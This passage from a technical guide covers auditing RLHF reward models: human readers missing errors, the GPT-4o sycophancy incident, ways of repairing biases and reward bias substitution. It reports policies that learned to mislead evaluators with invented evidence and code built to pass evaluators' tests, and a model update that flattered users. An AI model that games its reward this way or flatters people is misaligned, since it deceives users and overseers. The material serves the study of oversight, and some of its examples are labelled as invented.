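Readers sometimes miss faults that are present in the completions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people spotted a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

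In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team trained this policy against two reward models, a task-specific one that learned from people's judgements of such arguments and a general one that learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a policy of similar size wrote a program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

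For each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The 35 people who judged the question-answering task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
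| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely changed, but between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the policies were trained, so the results were not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless either.

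Before training, the question-answering policy sometimes argued for option A and ended up defending option B, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming policy wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test an evaluator thought of. In one published example, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program written before training passed 58.3%. The evaluator's own tests found errors in the earlier program but not in the later one.

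Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a trained model could be fooled in the same way. An audit before training is somewhat easier, because the policy hasn't yet learned to score well with the reward model. But even before training, evaluators approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers. If 10 of the top 50 completions were wrong and a reader approved 41% of those 10, the reader would catch about six. Reading only the top completions could make the reader miss a larger share of errors if the reward model scores persuasive errors highly.

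*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) disputes how the policies came to mislead people. On the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the passage. The training code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A policy that usually couldn't find the right answer could still earn reward by arguing well.

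The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the full passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup. According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators can't check everything, but their paper doesn't mention it.

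The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the prompts. This fault was less severe, but it could still have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

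The critique matters less for the study's finding about readers, who did approve many wrong answers, including answers from before training. They had up to three minutes per answer, while the earlier estimate for an audit allowed two minutes per text. Two or three minutes is enough to check a simple fact, but reading a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour. For prompts with long documents or code, an auditor would do better to read fewer completions and check each one properly. The auditor should also look at the exact text the reward model receives, since a truncated prompt can make it favour plausible errors.

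### When good numbers overrule uneasy readers

Developers may not act on a problem even when people notice it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning will always push hardest on whichever objective is easiest to move.

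An audit that examines each reward separately can miss this kind of fault. Suppose the main reward takes 0.6 points off a flattering answer and the ratings reward adds 0.4. With equal weights, flattery loses 0.2 points. If developers double the weight on the ratings reward, flattery gains 0.2 points, although neither reward has changed. An auditor should therefore select top completions by the combined score, using the same weights as training.

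Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but they didn't identify it as the problem here, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

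OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease, because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches on the basis of qualitative evidence, even when user tests look good.

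Auditors reading a reward model's top completions can expect the same pressure as the GPT-4o testers, who were using a finished model. Lambert notes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, which makes it feel risky to rely on a qualitative judgement. An auditor who reports flattery in 21 of 50 top completions and 8 of 50 comparison completions has a stronger case than one who reports that the answers feel wrong. But someone has to identify what feels wrong before anyone can count it, and the GPT-4o testers had not yet done that.

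### People compared with automated audits

Automated searches avoid some of these problems, but it is unknown whether they find more faults than human readers. A literature search on this topic in October 2026 found no controlled comparison in which people and an automated method audited the same reward model.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests automated auditors, built with a tool called Petri, that probe a language model while a judge model scores its behaviour. Some auditors also received extra material, such as example transcripts from a related benchmark, and the results could depend on what they received. This is a reason not to treat an automated audit as a fixed standard to measure people against. But the experiment compares automated auditors with one another, and they audit the behaviour of language models, not reward models.

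It would be fairly simple to compare human readers directly with an automated search. Researchers could plant known biases in several reward models, give both the same scored completions, and count the planted biases each found and the false alarms each raised. People could manage to read 50 response pairs, the number from which He and colleagues drew six suspected artefacts. It would take about 40 trials of each method to reliably distinguish one that finds half the biases from one that finds 80%. Wang and colleagues have already published code for planting biases, so much of the work would be the reading.

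## Deciding what to change, and reading again

Once developers have confirmed an artefact with paired tests, they can accept it, repair the comparison data, correct the reward model, subtract a penalty from its scores or limit training. The choice depends on how far training would spread the artefact, how many prompts it affects and how much worse it makes the responses for users.

### Choosing a response

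Ideally, training multiplies the odds of a feature worth g points by e^(g/β) if nothing else changes, so developers can roughly estimate how common an artefact will become. The empty disclaimer in the earlier invented example added 0.45 points. If 5% of the policy's answers contain one, a light run with β at 0.5 would raise the share to about 11%, and a heavy run with β at 0.1 would raise it to about 83%. Developers could tolerate this artefact in the light run but not in the heavy one.

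Developers can reasonably accept an artefact when its predicted spread is small and the user loses little, as with an occasional "Hope this helps!". They should still record it, since the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models also looked harmless at first.

Repairing the data takes the most work, because it requires new pairs and retraining. It is best kept for large effects and serious harms, such as confident guesses about medicines, and developers can aim the new pairs at one type of prompt. Editing a trained reward model takes less data, but the same edit usually applies to every answer, so it suits a feature that the model scores too highly on nearly all prompts.

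A penalty is even quicker, but it works only for features that a program can count, and it is safe only if users rarely want the feature. A penalty on bullets, for example, would spoil the how-to answers where readers liked bullets.

Limiting training, with a higher β or fewer steps, holds back every artefact, including those nobody has found, but it also holds back real improvement. This approach is most useful when the harm is serious and no fix is ready, or when readers distrust the top completions but can't say why.

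### Repairing the comparisons

The simplest way to repair the data is to balance it. Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 5,570 of 10,000 pairs. Dropping 1,140 of those 5,570 pairs at random leaves 4,430 on each side, so length alone no longer predicts the choice.

Attempts at balancing have had poor results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews them, including one by Singhal and colleagues on the datasets described earlier. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 points and the correlation hardly changed.

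*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025), which the review also cites, reports that balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. A policy trained on the balanced reward model won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. Balancing more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer, as did a design that gives length a separate output. Both methods weaken the link between length and score without checking whether the extra words were useful.

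Augmentation keeps the original pairs and adds new ones in which only the rejected answer has the artefact, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did to reduce the preference for vagueness. Developers can also add pairs in which the preferred answer contains a necessary warning and the rejected one omits it, so that the reward model doesn't learn to penalise every disclaimer.

A third approach changes the training objective. Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. They then retrain the reward model to match the annotators' choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the second network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the second keeps adapting to whatever link to length remains. Accuracy rose on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, fell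 on pairs where they had preferred the longer one, and fell slightly overall. The team argues that the lost accuracy came from a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the pairs where people preferred it. That is plausible, but a reward model that had stopped rewarding useful detail would show the same fall.

### Editing a trained reward model

The correction that Fein and colleagues applied to length and hedging has four steps:

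1. Collect answers to the same questions that differ in the feature, such as a verbose and a concise version of each correct solution.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the list of numbers, h, that its last layer produces at the end of each answer.
3. Subtract the average h of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
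4. When scoring a new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p before computing the score. At α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

For example, if the vectors had only two numbers each, p could be (0.6, 0.8) and h could be (2, 1). Then p·h is 2, and the corrected h is h − 2p = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. Real reward models use vectors with thousands of numbers, so the corrected h keeps most of the information.

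The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, which Fein and colleagues count as no worse than before under a test that allowed a loss of up to 5 points. More usefully for an audit, they also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. The average absolute within-prompt correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts, and the accuracy of the chosen maths answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They computed a new direction for the general prompts instead of reusing the one from maths problems, so developers should expect to compute one for their own prompts.

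The strength α also needs checking. In the test of confidence labels, α = 1 raised the correlation between one model's preferred label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. With α = 0.5, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

The method does not work on some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward models could otherwise get right, the models favoured responses that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

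Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons to estimate how two answers would score if they were equal in length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they correlate every neuron's activity with it across 500 examples and select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations. At scoring time, they set these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values, so that an answer's length can no longer affect its score through them.

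The gains were small. On the comparisons where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the GRM reward model's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The team also trained Llama-3-8B on GRM's choices, with and without the intervention, and compared the results with those from a simple length penalty of 0.001 points per character.

| | Characters per answer | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
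|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,968 | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| GRM unchanged | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| GRM with the neuron intervention | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| GRM with the length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |

The intervention improved both win rates but did not shorten the answers. The penalty made them much shorter and gave the best corrected win rate, but it lowered the ordinary win rate by 7 points. Which result is better depends on whether the characters removed were padding, which can't be determined from a win rate.

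BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, changes only the last layer, the weights w that turn h into a score. It works in three stages:

1. A small network learns to describe the difference in h between preferred and rejected answers, with one number reserved for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. Natural differences and deliberate rewrites teach it what each number stands for. A separate term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that the rewriter's habits don't count as an attribute.
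2. For each attribute, the method finds the direction in h that varies with it and reduces the weight that w gives to that direction. It picks the strength that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs within a fixed budget.
3. For a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top-ranked edit, or several combined. This stage needs no human preferences.

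Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on a new set of human votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choice. A retraining method based on augmented data gained between 4 and 5 points on each. Even after the largest gain, average accuracy on the new set was only about 51%, up from 33%. All three benchmarks emphasise cases where style misleads, so they provide little evidence about answers whose length or formatting is justified. The edits cover only a fixed list of attributes, so they would not have corrected a preference for triple spaces.

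Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to select answers and to train policies. Verbosity and sycophancy fell, and a judge model rated quality about the same. These results are better evidence that the edit worked than benchmark accuracy is, but an edit can also change features that nobody measured.

### When a repair moves the problem

Training still optimizes for high scores after one feature is removed from the reward, so a policy that can no longer gain by writing more may gain by changing something else that the reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a likely substitute for length. A policy trained to shorten its answers may drop hedges because they take up words, and many reward models already score unhedged answers higher.

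The team works out a simple case in which a reward model adds together length, confidence and true quality, and a repair deletes the length term. With suitable units and bell-shaped distributions, the repair changes the trained policy's average on any other feature by

−(the feature's correlation with length) / β,

where the correlation is the one found in the starting policy's answers. Suppose longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and better (0.3). Deleting the length term then raises confidence by 0.5/β and lowers quality by 0.3/β. With another policy, whose longer answers are equally confident but worse (0 and −0.5), the same repair leaves confidence alone and raises quality by 0.5/β.

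A benchmark with a fixed set of answers gives identical results in both cases, because the reward model, the repair and the answers are the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a benchmark can distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof holds only if the benchmark's answers don't come from the policy. An auditor who samples from the policy can do better by weighting each completion by e^(score/β) or, more simply, by reading the completions that the repaired reward model now scores highest. Both methods become unreliable once training leads the policy to write text that it rarely wrote at the start, so a short training run is a stronger check.

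To show substitution in practice, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
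| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on open questions the heavily penalised policy was wrong far more often and slightly more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Ordinary training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Agreement with users who challenged a correct answer didn't change significantly.

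The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that substitution was the cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lost accuracy. The team didn't test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident, so the penalty may simply have removed something useful from the answers. The unpenalised runs had also lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because training capped them at 256 tokens, so length was not much of a problem to begin with. The 95% interval for the lowest trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one policy and one reward model. Still, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have approved the penalty.

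In a second experiment, five reward models chose the best of 64 answers after a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. The average correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, within prompts, which is where the models choose between answers. On maths problems, the accuracy of the AllenAI model's chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The correction by Fein and colleagues did better on most measures, though with the AllenAI model its choices won only 46.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected model's. Three people worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

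Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found too little reported on any of them to rule out substitution. For twelve, the published results showed that the trained policy improved, but not what happened to a full set of other features. The team recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a length penalty could also favour flattery.

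### Reading again after a repair

After every repair, developers need to read the top completions again and recount every feature on the coding sheet. The easiest way to start is to rescore the stored completions. Suppose the repaired reward model gives a different completion the top score for 18 of 50 prompts. Readers compare the old and new top completions for those 18 without knowing which is which, and a program recounts length, bold text, lists and hedges across all 50. Readers also need some unused prompts, because developers may have tuned the repair to these 50.

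The check should also include the standard deviation of the scores. If a repair halves every score difference, accuracy on pairs stays the same, but training behaves as if the KL penalty coefficient β had doubled. The policy may then look less biased only because it has learned less from the reward model.

When the new highest-scoring completions are worse, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying the repair at partial strength. If half the correction improves the answers and the full correction harms them, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried useful information, and developers need a repair that separates the useful cases from the rest. Developers who plan to reuse the reward model should also repeat the check with a second policy from a different model family.

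### Reading while training runs

Reading before training can't cover text that the policy has yet to learn to write, so developers also need to read samples at fixed intervals during the run. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained against a proxy for 50 steps at a time, then had an expert grade 100 fresh answers. If the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, they stopped training, collected new written feedback and updated the proxy.

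The "expert" was a stronger language model standing in for a person. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The proxy was the same model as the policy, instructed to act as a grader. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but took roughly 100,000 expert-graded answers. The table shows how much of that gain each method recovered when it used fewer of them.

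| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated, best checkpoint kept | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy updated through its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy updated by fine-tuning on the feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the instructions helped with stories, mostly at the first update, but for plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better. It used updates at fixed intervals instead of the stopping rule, so its success is evidence that fresh feedback helps, but not that the stopping rule does.

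Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied between runs, and Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse. A developer who stops a run should therefore go back to the last good checkpoint. In the experiments with instructions, picking answers on which the proxy seemed unsure or wrong produced no better proxies than picking answers at random, so a random sample is good enough for feedback.

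People can't grade as quickly as a language model, but they can apply a similar rule. Every 100 steps, the developer samples one answer to each of the same 50 prompts, and readers compare it blind with the answer from the best checkpoint so far. The developer stops the run if readers prefer the older answer for at least 33 of the 50 prompts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, this would happen in 1.6% of checks, so the risk of a false alarm over six checks is at most 10%. If readers truly preferred the older answers 70% of the time, one check would detect it 78% of the time. At two minutes per text, six checks take about 20 hours of reading. Between checks, a program can count words and formatting every few steps, and readers can start the next check early if either rises sharply.

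### The audit record

A second person should be able to repeat the audit from a one-page record and the files it names. They can rescore the stored completions, confirm which ones scored highest, recode ten randomly chosen pairs and recalculate the tests. Here is an invented record for the empty disclaimer.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Models | Reward model v3, policy checkpoint 1200; file checksums attached |
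| Prompts | 50 drawn at random from the training prompts, seed 11; none in the reward model's training data |
| Sampling | 16 completions each, temperature 1.0, training system prompt, limit of 2,048 tokens; 3 completions hit the limit |
| Reading | Top completion beside a fresh random one; two readers, blind to scores; kappa for disclaimers 0.74 |
| Count | Disclaimer only in the top completion 14 times, only in the comparison 4 times |
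| Paired test | 40 pairs: disclaimer adds 0.45 points (SD 1.1); readers prefer it in 7 of 40 |
| Length control | Neutral sentence of equal length adds 0.06 points |
| Other features | All seven codes counted; lists tested and accepted on how-to questions |
| Decision | Repair the data: β will be 0.1, and the artefact appears on all prompt types |
| Repair | 600 pairs added with an empty disclaimer in the rejected answer, 200 with a needed warning in the preferred one |
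| Retest | Disclaimer adds 0.05 points; accuracy on held-out pairs 71% before and after; SD of scores 2.1, then 2.0 |
| Second reading | On 40 questions nobody can answer, top completions that admit this fell from 21 to 10 (13 lost, 2 gained, p = 0.007) |
| Second decision | Do not start training. Add pairs that prefer justified doubt to a guess, retrain and read again |
| Stopping rule | 50 fixed prompts every 100 steps; stop if readers prefer the older answer in 33 or more |
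| Not checked | Conversations of more than one turn; languages other than English |
| Signed | Auditor, second reader, person who approved the decision, dates |
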